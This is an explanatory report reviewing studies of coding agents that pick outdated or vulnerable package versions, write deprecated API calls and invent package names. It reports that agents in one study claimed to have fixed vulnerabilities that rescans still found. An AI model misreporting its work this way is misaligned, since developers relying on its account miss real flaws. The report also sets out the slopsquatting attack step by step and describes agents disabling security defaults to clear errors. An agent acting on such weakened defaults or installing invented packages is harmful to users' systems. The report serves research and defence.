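Caution also contributed to the failures. In 30 attempts without the scanner, the agent stayed within the package's current major version instead of taking the major upgrade that would fix every flaw. A smaller upgrade is less likely to break the project, but it may fix only some of the flaws. In 15 failures, the fixed release needed a newer version of Python than the project used. The agent applied the fix only for newer versions of Python, so the project kept the vulnerable release.

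The attempt failed in 124 tasks, counting broken builds and tests as well as remaining vulnerabilities. In 70 of those, the agent claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that the new scan still found, so a developer who relied on the agent's account would have missed them.

The rate may be lower than 21% in ordinary use. The researchers blocked GitHub so that the agent could not copy a project's eventual fix, but this also cut off access to GitHub's advisories and the release notes that many projects publish there. They also judged every attempt by Snyk's database, and vulnerability databases sometimes disagree about which release fixes a flaw. A version that Snyk flags might therefore be listed as safe in the database the agent consulted.

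### Agents and humans in real projects

Benchmark tasks force a choice that real work may seldom require. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) instead examined pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The data came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents, and covered 2,807 popular projects in seven ecosystems.

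The researchers extracted 117,062 changes to the packages that these projects declared. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public at the time. They did the same for pull requests by humans.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
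| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among these | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose known-vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as humans did. A patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the humans'.

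The best hint that old knowledge was involved is the difference in how the agents' and humans' vulnerable versions could be fixed. For 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable versions, the nearest fix was in a later major version, while humans more often chose a version that a patch release would fix. We would expect this difference if agents often chose releases from old version series that no longer received fixes. However, Singla and colleagues did not measure the age of the versions, and some projects may have needed the older series.

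The net effect looks worse for agents than the evidence supports. Of the 1,414-point gap between −98 and +1,316, 1,149 comes from humans fixing more vulnerabilities and only 265 from agents introducing more vulnerable versions. Removing a vulnerable package also counted as a fix, and humans made about 23,700 removals against the agents' 15,700, so part of the human lead may come from deleting packages rather than choosing better versions.

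Humans and agents were probably doing different work, too. The human pull requests averaged 9.6 dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for the agents'. Many of the human ones may have been maintenance work to update or clean up packages. Singla and colleagues say they do not know whether the two groups had the same tasks or constraints, and treat the human figures only as context.

The flaws that humans introduced were also more severe on average. Critical flaws made up 23.3% of the humans' total and 12.0% of the agents'. But agents introduced more flaws overall, since one version can have several, so humans introduced 305 critical flaws and agents 290. Both groups introduced just under 0.8 critical flaws for every 100 packages they added or updated. The agents' excess was in the categories below critical, including 629 high-severity flaws against the humans' 284.

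Authorship is less clear than the two columns suggest, because humans may have chosen some of the package versions in pull requests counted as the agents' work. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined agent pull requests from the same collection for leaked passwords and keys, and found that human collaborators had introduced 67.6% of the genuine ones.

Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked at how often agents add packages. Of 26,760 agent pull requests from AIDev in four languages, only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency. Together they added 2,128 packages, many of them in pull requests that set up a whole new project. Maintainers merged 57% of the 345 pull requests, so many of the agents' choices never reached a project's main code.

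When agents added a package, they stated a version in 75% of cases. They always did so in Go and TypeScript, but less than half the time in C#. Twist and Zhang call stating a version good practice because it makes an installation easier to repeat, but it can also do harm if the agent's memory is outdated. Twist and Zhang did not check how old the stated versions were.

The two studies disagree on how many packages agents added. By Singla and colleagues' figures, agents added about 24,000 (45% of their changes), eleven times Twist and Zhang's count. Singla and colleagues covered more ecosystems, and Twist and Zhang left out lockfiles, but it is unclear whether this explains so large a gap. The counting method may affect the percentages less than the totals, but a few very large pull requests could influence both.

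### Newer agents, older data

These pull requests come from 2025, before current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A larger release of AIDev runs to March 2026, but Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found that it lacks much of the information about which files each pull request changed. None of this information was missing for January 2025, but more than 30% was missing by October and 66% by March 2026. They attribute the gaps to GitHub's data service, which leaves out file details for very large pull requests. Because of the gaps, they limited their study, published in October 2026, to June and July 2025.

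Both of the newer agents relied on memory for workflow files, so it matters whether anyone reviews changes to those files. Soualhi and Suleiman studied agent pull requests that changed application code together with deployment files, which include GitHub Actions workflows. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of these pull requests merged without review by anyone else, typically in under 31 minutes. They made up only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests, but an old tag in one of them would often have been merged without a second person seeing it.

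In July 2026, Sakib and colleagues reported on similar files. They selected 4,022 agent pull requests that changed high-risk files, such as workflow files and shell scripts, and used two language models to look for "security smells", which are patterns that suggest a risk. They flagged 38.9% of the pull requests. Supply-chain problems made up 82.3% of the smells, and most of these were movable tags or installations with no fixed version. When checked against human labels, about 91% of the flagged smells were correct, and the models found about 78% of the smells that humans had marked.

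That 38.9% is not a rate of old or vulnerable versions, since it includes install commands with no version, which fetch the latest release. Sakib and colleagues count these commands as a smell because the code they fetch can change without anyone editing the project, while Sharma and colleagues count them as fresh. The entry `actions/checkout@v4` fails both tests because it excludes the latest release and its tag can be moved to different code.

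### Surveys and vendors' figures

In 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, surveyed 308 people who work on software security. According to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), 60% said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, and 16% said the opposite. Of those surveyed, 83% worried about the extra maintenance from a high volume of updates, while 44% felt prepared for it.

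This is compatible with the finding that only 1.3% of agent pull requests add a dependency, because agents can produce many pull requests. But Linux Foundation Research's *AI Security Survey* (2026) recorded impressions, not the versions the tools had chosen. Its respondents were partly self-selected, because the invitation to take part was open. The article's author also runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors.

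Endor Labs, a company that sells tools for checking dependencies, reported a much higher risk. It found that only one in five versions recommended by AI coding assistants was safe, meaning that the version existed and had no known vulnerability. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* reports that between 44% and 49% of the dependencies had known vulnerabilities, depending on the model. If all the other unsafe recommendations were for versions or packages that do not exist, those made up roughly another third. The safe share rose to 57% when the agents had security tools.

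Endor Labs' *State of Dependency Management 2025* (2025) covers recommendations for packages from PyPI, npm, Maven and NuGet. The recommendations came from the company's large-scale test, not from changes to real projects. The result may be accurate for the 2025 models and the packages tested, but Endor Labs has a commercial interest in it. The result is also weak evidence about an agent that runs `uv add`.

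The same figure appeared in November 2026, in a report on trust in dependencies by CleanStart (2026), another software security company. Mitchell (2026), in *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk*, says that only 20% of tested AI recommendations were valid and free of known vulnerabilities, which is almost the same definition Endor Labs used. He also says that CleanStart compiled its report from published audits, surveys and other existing material. One of its samples has 947 commercial codebases, the same number that Black Duck (2026) analyzed for its annual report. CleanStart almost certainly repeated Endor Labs' result, so its report is neither independent evidence nor a more recent measurement.

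### Why the rates are so far apart

The published rates run from about 2% to more than 50%, largely because they describe different faults in different samples.

| Source | Rate | Fault | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | 2.46% | Version with a vulnerability already public at the time | Packages that agents added or updated in real pull requests |
| Pasiunaite and colleagues | 21% | Upgrade to a version that is still vulnerable | Upgrades of packages that were vulnerable to begin with |
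| Sharma and colleagues | 29% and 39% | Entry that excludes the latest release | Runs in which the agent declared the target package |
| PinTrace | 37% to 56% | At least one version with a known CVE | Python tasks, by models without tools |
| Supply & Demand Chain Executive, on Endor Labs' test | 44% to 49% | Version with a known vulnerability | Dependencies in a vendor's test |

Whether a pin counts as a failure depends on the date of the check as well as the fault being checked. If an agent had pinned requests 2.31.0 in March 2024, the pin would have counted as neither stale nor vulnerable then, but PinTrace, which uses advisories published later, would count it as vulnerable. An agent that wrote the same pin in June 2024, after the first advisory and the release of the fix, would fail on every measure.

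The rates also use different units. PinTrace's figure of around 50% is a share of tasks. Agents in real pull requests chose 924 vulnerable versions, so at most 2.8% of the 33,596 pull requests had one. In most pull requests the agent had no package to choose, while every PinTrace task involved at least one.

The gap is still large when measured per package. GPT-5.4's rate in PinTrace was 40.5% of package uses, about sixteen times the agents' 2.46%. PinTrace included only packages with at least one published CVE, whereas real projects also use many packages that have never had one. PinTrace's models also couldn't see a project's existing files or run package manager commands, as the agents could. The later advisories also raise PinTrace's rate. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the tools.

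## What goes wrong when an agent writes code for an interface that has changed?

An agent that runs `uv add torch` gets the current release of PyTorch, a Python package for machine learning. But the agent writes much of its code from memory, so it may call functions that PyTorch's maintainers have since renamed, changed or removed.

### One calculation, three function names

Suppose a program must calculate a price per kilogram from three purchases of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms that cost 2, 4 and 6 dollars. PyTorch can do this by least squares, which finds the price with the smallest total squared error. The function for this has had three names. The maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in August 2019 in favor of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in June 2021 in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

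```python
weights = torch.tensor([[1.], [2.], [3.]])
costs   = torch.tensor([[2.], [4.], [6.]])

torch.gels(costs, weights)[0][:1]       # 2.0 in early releases
torch.lstsq(costs, weights)[0][:1]      # 2.0 in later ones
torch.linalg.lstsq(weights, costs)[0]   # 2.0 today
torch.linalg.lstsq(costs, weights)[0]   # 0.5 today
```

The old functions took the costs first, while the new one takes the weights first. The old functions also returned a matrix factorization, which the new one leaves out. They could add extra rows below the answer, which is why the code keeps only the first row.

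In current PyTorch, both old calls fail with an error. `torch.gels` no longer exists, and `torch.lstsq` remains only to raise an error, with a message that includes the replacement and a warning that the arguments are reversed. An agent that runs the code will see the message and can correct the call.

The last line of the example fails silently. An agent could write that line by updating the name but keeping the old argument order. PyTorch accepts the call because both inputs have the same shape, and returns 0.5 kilograms per dollar instead of 2 dollars per kilogram.

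The same code can also give a different result in a new version of a library. In NumPy 1, `np.float32(16777216) + 1.0` gives 16777217. NumPy 2 gives 16777216 because it keeps the result as a 32-bit float, which cannot represent 16777217. NumPy raises no error or warning, so only a test that checks such a value would reveal the change.

### Old code leads to old calls

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often language models write deprecated calls. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built PinTrace.) They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, and found 28,125 pieces of public code that used a function from one of these pairs. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, continue it. These models are now far out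 of date.

| Function in the original code | Prompts | Deprecated share of the models' calls |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | 9,022 | 70% to 90% |
| Replacement | 19,103 | 9% to 18% |
| Both together | 28,125 | 25% to 37% |

These shares cover only completions that used one of the two functions, which were 9% to 23% of the total. Deprecated calls therefore appeared in about 3% to 8% of all completions.

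The surrounding code matters so much because a language model continues the text it is given, and old code contains other signs of its age, such as variable names and calls to related functions. One piece of code in the study checks that PyTorch is at least version 1.9 before calling `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and that check is a strong hint about which function comes next. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that, for the six models whose probabilities they could inspect, the deprecated function was the more likely continuation in old code and the replacement was more likely in newer code. Some of this effect may be due to memorization, since the models may have seen the same public files in training.

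Results also varied by library, with a deprecated share of around 50% to 70% for PyTorch but mostly below 20% for NumPy. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble when a function gets a new name but is still used in the same way. They give `torch.lstsq` as an example and say its parameters stayed the same, but their order was actually reversed. A model that treats the old and new functions as interchangeable could therefore make the silent mistake described above.

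For a coding agent, the surrounding code is the user's project. Imitating the project's old calls is correct if the project pins an old PyTorch release, but it produces errors if the agent has just installed the current release.

### Have newer models improved?

Newer models do much better, but they still know changed functions less well than unchanged ones.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 short Python problems that each require a particular version of a library. In one, the model has to draw a chart with seaborn 0.13.0, which had replaced the option `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. GPT-4o-mini still used `bw`. The largest models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about half the problems. The library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so most models had probably seen them in training. The models had trouble matching what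 they knew to the right version.

Error messages helped GPT-4.1 correct its code. When the model saw the result of one failed test and tried again, its success on that test rose from 49% to 77%. On the hidden tests, which decided the score, it rose from 49% to 63%. Some repairs therefore passed the visible test without fully solving the problem.

There seem to be no published GitChameleon 2.0 scores for 2026 models. The best recent evidence is LibEvoBench, in which Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models filled in missing calls in real code, named functions from descriptions, and recalled functions' parameters. The researchers calculated separate scores for functions that stayed the same across all tested releases and for those that maintainers added, removed or altered.

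| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 67.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |

The gap halved for OpenAI's models in the year between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, and also narrowed for Anthropic's and Google's. It may be narrower still in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the test did not include.

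Models seem to do worse on changed functions both because they haven't learned some of the changes and because their knowledge of the old interface outweighs what they have learned of the new one. For models whose training cutoff fell within the tested range of releases, scores on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on unchanged functions stayed flat.

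The lower scores do not always mean broken code. When models named the wrong function, they almost never chose one from another version. More often, they chose a different function from the right version or invented one. When GPT-5.5 filled in calls to functions whose parameters had changed, only 1.5% to 2.2% of the parameters it wrote belonged to another version. LibEvoBench also compares the answer with the original code without running it, so a working alternative can count as wrong. VersionExec, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), avoids this problem by running each program under an older and a newer release.

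Telling the models which version to use made almost no difference. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch completions, each with the version stated, and it never used the tool. Nothing prompts a model to check a function if it doesn't recognize that the function has changed. But the task required only a short piece of code, and an agent with a whole project to finish might search more.

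### Agents that can run the code

A coding agent can usually run its code and read any error messages, which should help it fix the failures that produce them. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Update from Hell*, using 203 package upgrades from real projects. In each, an automated tool had proposed a new version, and a person had to change the project's code to make it work. The agents were given the old project and told to upgrade the package within an hour. Hidden tests then checked the result.

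One task involved glob, a JavaScript package that finds files by name pattern. Code for version 8 called `glob.sync(path)`, but version 10 required `globSync(path)` and a different import line. The old call appeared in both the program and its tests.

The best agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI running GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49%). The harness made a large difference, since the same model completed only 34% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 completed between 39% and 43%, depending on the harness. Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. These rates are for difficult upgrades, because the study excluded those that needed no code changes.

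Silent failures are harder for an agent to find. Luo and colleagues mention a case that Spotify reported in September 2026, in which an automated upgrade passed the company's checks but failed after deployment and affected users. Writing more tests may not be enough. Pasiunaite and colleagues cite an attempt to generate tests that would pass before an upgrade and fail after it. The tests caught at most 30% of a set of known breaking upgrades, and nearly all the failures they caught were crashes.

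### When the chosen version does not install

If an agent writes a package version from memory, the code may fail before it makes any call. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in PinTrace by installing each answer's packages in a fresh Python 3.12 environment and running a type checker, which looks for errors such as calls to functions that the installed release lacks. When models wrote versions in comments, 20% to 63% of their answers passed.

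Installation failure was the most common problem for every model, affecting 124 of GPT-5.4's 1,000 tasks and 472 of Qwen3-235B's. The most frequent cause was that the chosen versions needed incompatible versions of another package.

For GPT-5.4, the checker reported missing attributes in 58 tasks, failed imports in 39 and unsuitable arguments in 55. Together, these 152 interface problems outnumber the installation failures, though some were probably false alarms. In a second set of 724 tasks that came with tests, the checker rejected 164 of GPT-5.4's answers, but 59 of those passed their tests. Those 59 are 8% of all 724 tasks, which the study gives as the false-alarm rate, and 36% of the rejected answers.

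On those 724 tasks, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% when they wrote package versions in comments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7%, and 611 of its answers stopped with an error before any test could run. It passed 49% when it wrote a requirements file, where it mostly left versions out. Besides the problems with versions, the comment format led some models to write malformed code.

The researchers repeated the test on four versions of Python. The table shows the share of answers that installed and passed the type checker, again with versions in comments.

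| Python version | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 58% | 63% | 9% |
| 3.10 | 91% | 92% | 75% |
| 3.12 | 34% | 41% | 79% |
| 3.14 | 14% | 19% | 28% |

For most models, the rate fell sharply between Python 3.10 and 3.12. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of distutils in Python 3.12, a module that many older packages need during installation. Maintainers usually publish ready-built files only for the Python versions that exist at the time. On a newer Python, the package manager has to build the package itself, and an old build script fails if it tries to import distutils. NumPy 1.24.3, the NumPy release the models chose most often, has no ready-built files for Python 3.12, which NumPy first supported in version 1.26.0.

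GPT-5.4 chose newer releases and had no trouble with Python 3.12, but its rate fell sharply at 3.14. Distutils cannot explain this second drop, because Python 3.12 had already removed it. A more likely explanation is that many of the releases in GPT-5.4's training data had no ready-built files for Python 3.14, which came out in October 2025, after the model's cutoff.

Answers without version numbers showed the opposite pattern. They did badly on old Python versions, partly because the study filled in each package's latest release even if it didn't support the Python version. A package manager would normally have picked an older, compatible release.

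Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether the version or the code was at fault by changing only the versions. They took answers that had failed to install and whose chosen versions had no known CVEs. For each package that might be responsible, they tried up to three releases on either side of the chosen one, with at most 40 combinations per task.

This repaired the installation in 17% of GPT-5.4's cases and 55% of Qwen3-30B's, with the other models in between. Across all ten models, it repaired 746 of 1,657 installations (45%), and 526 of those answers also passed the type checker. In the repaired cases, the version was clearly the cause of the failure. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the other failures, some of which might have needed a release further away. Only five of the repairs introduced a new CVE.

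### From an old call to an old library

An agent can fix the error from an outdated call in a way that creates a security problem. Suppose an agent writes `method_whitelist`, the removed urllib3 option from the earlier example, and the program fails with the current release. The agent can rename the option to `allowed_methods`, or it can keep the old code and add `urllib3<2` to the manifest. Both repairs remove the error, and the tests may pass with either one.

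However, the second repair installs a 1.26 release, which has known flaws. One of them, CVE-2025-66418, lets a malicious server use up a program's memory and processing power with a specially compressed response. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.6.0, which the new manifest entry excludes. The agent may have chosen a vulnerable version unintentionally while looking for one that worked with its code.

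Interface changes matter most when a security flaw is fixed only in a later major version, because maintainers are most likely to change the interface in a major version. In security scans of customers' projects from April to September 2026, Pasiunaite and colleagues found that 29% of Python flaws with a known fix required a major version upgrade.

No published study seems to have measured how often agents downgrade a package to make their own outdated code work. In one run of the Kotlin task described earlier, Sharma and colleagues saw DeepSeek download Java 8 to build an old release, but the project's requirements justified that choice.

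There is better evidence that agents avoid difficult upgrades, which differs from downgrading because the old version is already in the project. When Pasiunaite and colleagues asked Claude Code to fix vulnerable packages without a scanner, it succeeded in 70% of minor and patch upgrades but only 42% of major ones. The vulnerability remained in 107 of its 124 failures. If the researchers had checked only that the project installed, built and passed its tests, the agent's success rate would have been about 93% instead of 60%. An agent that relies on those checks therefore gets little warning that a vulnerability remains.

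Human developers also stay on older package versions when an update breaks their code. According to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, JavaScript developers commonly respond by narrowing the range of versions they accept. Models' training data probably contains many examples of this.

In the pull requests described earlier, the vulnerable versions that agents chose often needed a major upgrade. Downgrading could also help explain this pattern, but so could agents remembering old versions. Researchers could distinguish the two by searching agents' logs for cases where a call fails and the agent then installs an older release.

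### Calls that are unsafe in themselves

Some old calls are dangerous even if the agent never downgrades anything, because maintainers changed them for security reasons. In the three Python examples below, the old behavior treats a file as safe even though it may come from an attacker.

| Old call | Danger | What changed | Repair that keeps the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| `yaml.load(f)` | A settings file could run code | PyYAML 6.0 requires the program to name a loader | `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader)` |
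| `torch.load(f)` | A saved model could run code | PyTorch 2.6 restricts what the file may contain by default | `torch.load(f, weights_only=False)` |
| `archive.extractall()` | An archive could write files outside the chosen folder | Python 3.14 blocks this by default | `archive.extractall(filter="fully_trusted")` |

In current versions of PyYAML and PyTorch, the old `yaml.load(f)` call fails with an error, and so does `torch.load(f)` if the file contains something the new default forbids. An agent trying only to clear the error can turn the protection off. That may be fine for a file the user created, but not for one downloaded from a stranger. The safe fix for PyYAML is `yaml.safe_load(f)`.

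The `extractall` call is different because the same code can be safe or unsafe depending on the Python version. It blocks such archives under Python 3.14 but not, by default, under 3.12. An agent could therefore remove this protection without editing the line if it moves a project to an older Python so that an old package will install.

Downgrading PyTorch to 2.5.1 is worse still. It restores the permissive default, and that release also has a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that lets a malicious file run code even when the program sets `weights_only=True`.

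It is unclear how often current models write these calls or choose the unsafe repairs. LibEvoBench covers PyTorch, but it groups functions by whether they changed, not why, so its scores don't measure either rate.

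## Are invented package names a symptom of stale knowledge?

An agent may also write a package name that does not exist in the registry, which researchers call a package hallucination. Most invented names never belonged to any package, so old training data does not explain them. It could explain some of the others, because maintainers do delete and rename packages.

### How slopsquatting works

Aikido, a software security company, described a case from January 2026. Two JavaScript packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, help programmers rewrite old code. A language model apparently merged their names into react-codeshift, which nobody had registered. The name first appeared in an upload of 47 AI-written "skills", instruction files for coding agents, and spread to 237 code repositories as people copied the files. Aikido's researcher Charlie Eriksen then registered the name on npm with a harmless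 placeholder package.

An attacker could have registered it first. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, credit Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular package names. The attack works like this:

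1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the package names in its answers.
2. The attacker looks up each name and keeps the ones that nobody has registered.
3. The attacker publishes a package under one of those names, with malicious code that runs during installation.
4. Someone else asks a similar question, and the model gives the same name.
5. That person, or their agent, installs the package.

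The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals or the victim's computer. Registering a package is free. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that collecting names from five models cost about $1,160 in model fees.

The attack depends on models repeating the names they invent, and they often do. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. In 43% of cases the model repeated the invented name all ten times, and in 39% it never repeated it. An attacker can find the names that recur by asking each question several times.

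A wrong name in a program doesn't install anything by itself. If a Python program imports a missing package, it stops with an error. The danger comes when someone tries to fix the error by installing the package. Similarly, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) points out that Rust's package manager downloads a package only if the manifest lists it. A coding agent can respond to the error by installing the package without a person seeing the name.

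### How often models invent names

The usual baseline is a 2025 USENIX Security study by Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. About half of the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

The researchers took package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the task required. They compared the names with January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were not on the lists. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

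In Communications of the ACM, Spracklen explained how a model can invent a package name. Models write names in pieces, and a model may begin with a few plausible pieces that no real package name starts with, so the finished name will be invented whatever the model writes next.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The rates below come from the fourth version of the study, published in November 2026.

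| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, partly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

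Churilov concludes that the 2026 models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names from import lines and install commands rather than asking the models to list packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open model Churilov tested, and it did about as well as the commercial ones. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 package names it gave.

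The rates also depend heavily on the questions the models are asked. Hillah and colleagues used ordinary programming tasks from BigCodeBench, a public benchmark, and found that modern coding models almost never invented a package. The researchers call slopsquatting a "tail-risk problem". In PinTrace, too, fewer than 1% of package uses had a wrong package name.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts. After a retry, their checker still flagged a package for 0% to 10% of routine tasks, but for 40% to 73% of prompts designed to draw out invented names. Churilov's prompts fall between these extremes. Models invented more names on the half of them that came from package descriptions, which often call for a specialized package, than on the Stack Overflow questions.

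### Why earlier figures were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, about a quarter higher than the current ones, because they wrongly counted some names as invented. The new version removed 1,592 of 7,955 mentions across all five models.

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| The name was the import name of a real package | 906 |
| The registry's rules do not allow the name | 305 |
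| The package already existed when the model named it | 299 |
| Unclear status or another reason | 82 |

The largest correction is for import names, which can differ from registry names. For example, `import PIL` loads a package called Pillow. The import line is correct, but a program that searches the registry for "PIL" may wrongly flag it as invented. Churilov removed such a name only if it never appeared in an install command. Installing the import name is a real mistake, because the command fetches whatever package has that exact name.

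The 299 mentions of existing packages came from the study's own stale data. The earlier versions checked names against package lists from 2025, so packages that developers registered later looked invented. For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries in November 2026. A name counted as missing only if two different lookups both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If someone had registered the package after the model named it, the name still counted as invented.

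Counting modules that come with Python, such as `json`, as invented packages can also inflate the figures, because these modules need no package from the registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* found that doing so would raise its average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov found no such modules among the names from the earlier versions. Spracklen and colleagues checked names only against the registries' lists, so their figures may include some.

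After the corrections, 104 names remained that all five models had invented, down from the 127 reported earlier. They are less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. This concentration helps an attacker, since registering one of these names could reach users of models from four companies.

Not all of these names can be registered. Four are in a part of npm where only the Ember project can publish. PyPI's security team reviewed the earlier list and found that PyPI's rules left only 41 of the Python names open to registration. Socket, a software security company, judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

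### Which wrong names are stale?

A wrong package name can arise in several ways, and only some of them involve old knowledge.

| Kind of name | Is it stale knowledge? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never existed | No | Most invented names |
| Import name used as a package name | Usually not | The largest correction in Churilov's study |
| Real package in another language | No | Up to 8.7% of invented Python names |
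| Once real, since deleted | Yes | 0.17% of invented Python names |
| Once malicious, since removed | Unclear | At least 23 names |
| Real, but abandoned or renamed | Yes | Not counted, because the name still exists |

The figure for deleted packages comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who had expected it to be much higher. They found 12,871 packages that people downloaded from PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but that were gone by January 2024. Only 133 of these were among the 76,489 different Python names that the models invented. The method would miss a deleted package if someone else had registered its name by January 2024, because the name would look valid. Even so, deleted packages would have to be many times more common among the invented names to explain a large share of them.

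Most of the invented names were not simple misspellings either. Only 13.4% were within one or two characters of a real Python package name, and nearly half differed by six or more. Some may have come from confusing Python with JavaScript, since 8.7% were real npm packages. But npm had about 5.1 million packages, so some of these matches could be coincidences.

Churilov's live check cannot show how many of the Python names once belonged to real packages, because PyPI gives the same "not found" response for a deleted package as for one that never existed. The npm registry keeps more information. The models named 14 npm packages that had disappeared from the registry before the test, compared with 536 names that Churilov counted as invented. Deleted packages may be a larger problem on npm than the 0.17% for Python suggests, but they are a small minority there too.

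#### Names with a history of malware

At least 23 of the names that models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The models may have learned these names while the packages were available, or from security reports about them. The overlap could also be a coincidence, because attackers and models both come up with names that sound plausible. Churilov did not test these explanations, so the 23 names are not clear evidence of stale knowledge.

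npm has replaced all 13 packages with its own placeholders, so an attacker can't register those names again. Churilov calls these names and the PyPI ones natural targets for slopsquatting, which seems too strong for the npm names. The 10 PyPI packages are gone, and Churilov does not report whether PyPI would let someone reuse their names.

#### Abandoned and renamed packages

The hallucination rates in studies of invented names don't include abandoned or renamed packages that still install, such as PyPDF2. These are probably the most common kind of stale package name.

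Sometimes the name alone doesn't reveal the cause. PIL, the original Python package for working with images, was last released in 2009. Pillow replaced it but kept the import name. A model that writes `pip install PIL` may be repeating advice from before Pillow existed or mistaking the import name for the package name.

This ambiguity affects one of Raj and Sahu's main results, that half of the names their checker flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI. They describe these names as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 36 of those 90 flags were for `pil`, and another name on the list belongs to a Mozilla project. So the result doesn't show that attackers have already registered half of the names that models invent.

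#### Can old knowledge lead to new inventions?

A model may also invent a name because it was trained before the right package existed. Spracklen and colleagues tested for this by comparing topics that were popular in 2023 with older ones. All 16 models invented more Python packages for the 2023 topics, by about 10% on average.

Churilov's results suggest that the training cutoff was not the main reason. The newer models had training data from well after 2023, but they invented more names for the 2023 prompts. The rates were 3.1% against 2.3% for Stack Overflow questions, and 5.4% against 4.8% for prompts based on package descriptions. The 2023 prompts probably involved less established packages, which people had written less about. If so, a later cutoff helps only if the newer training data covers those packages.

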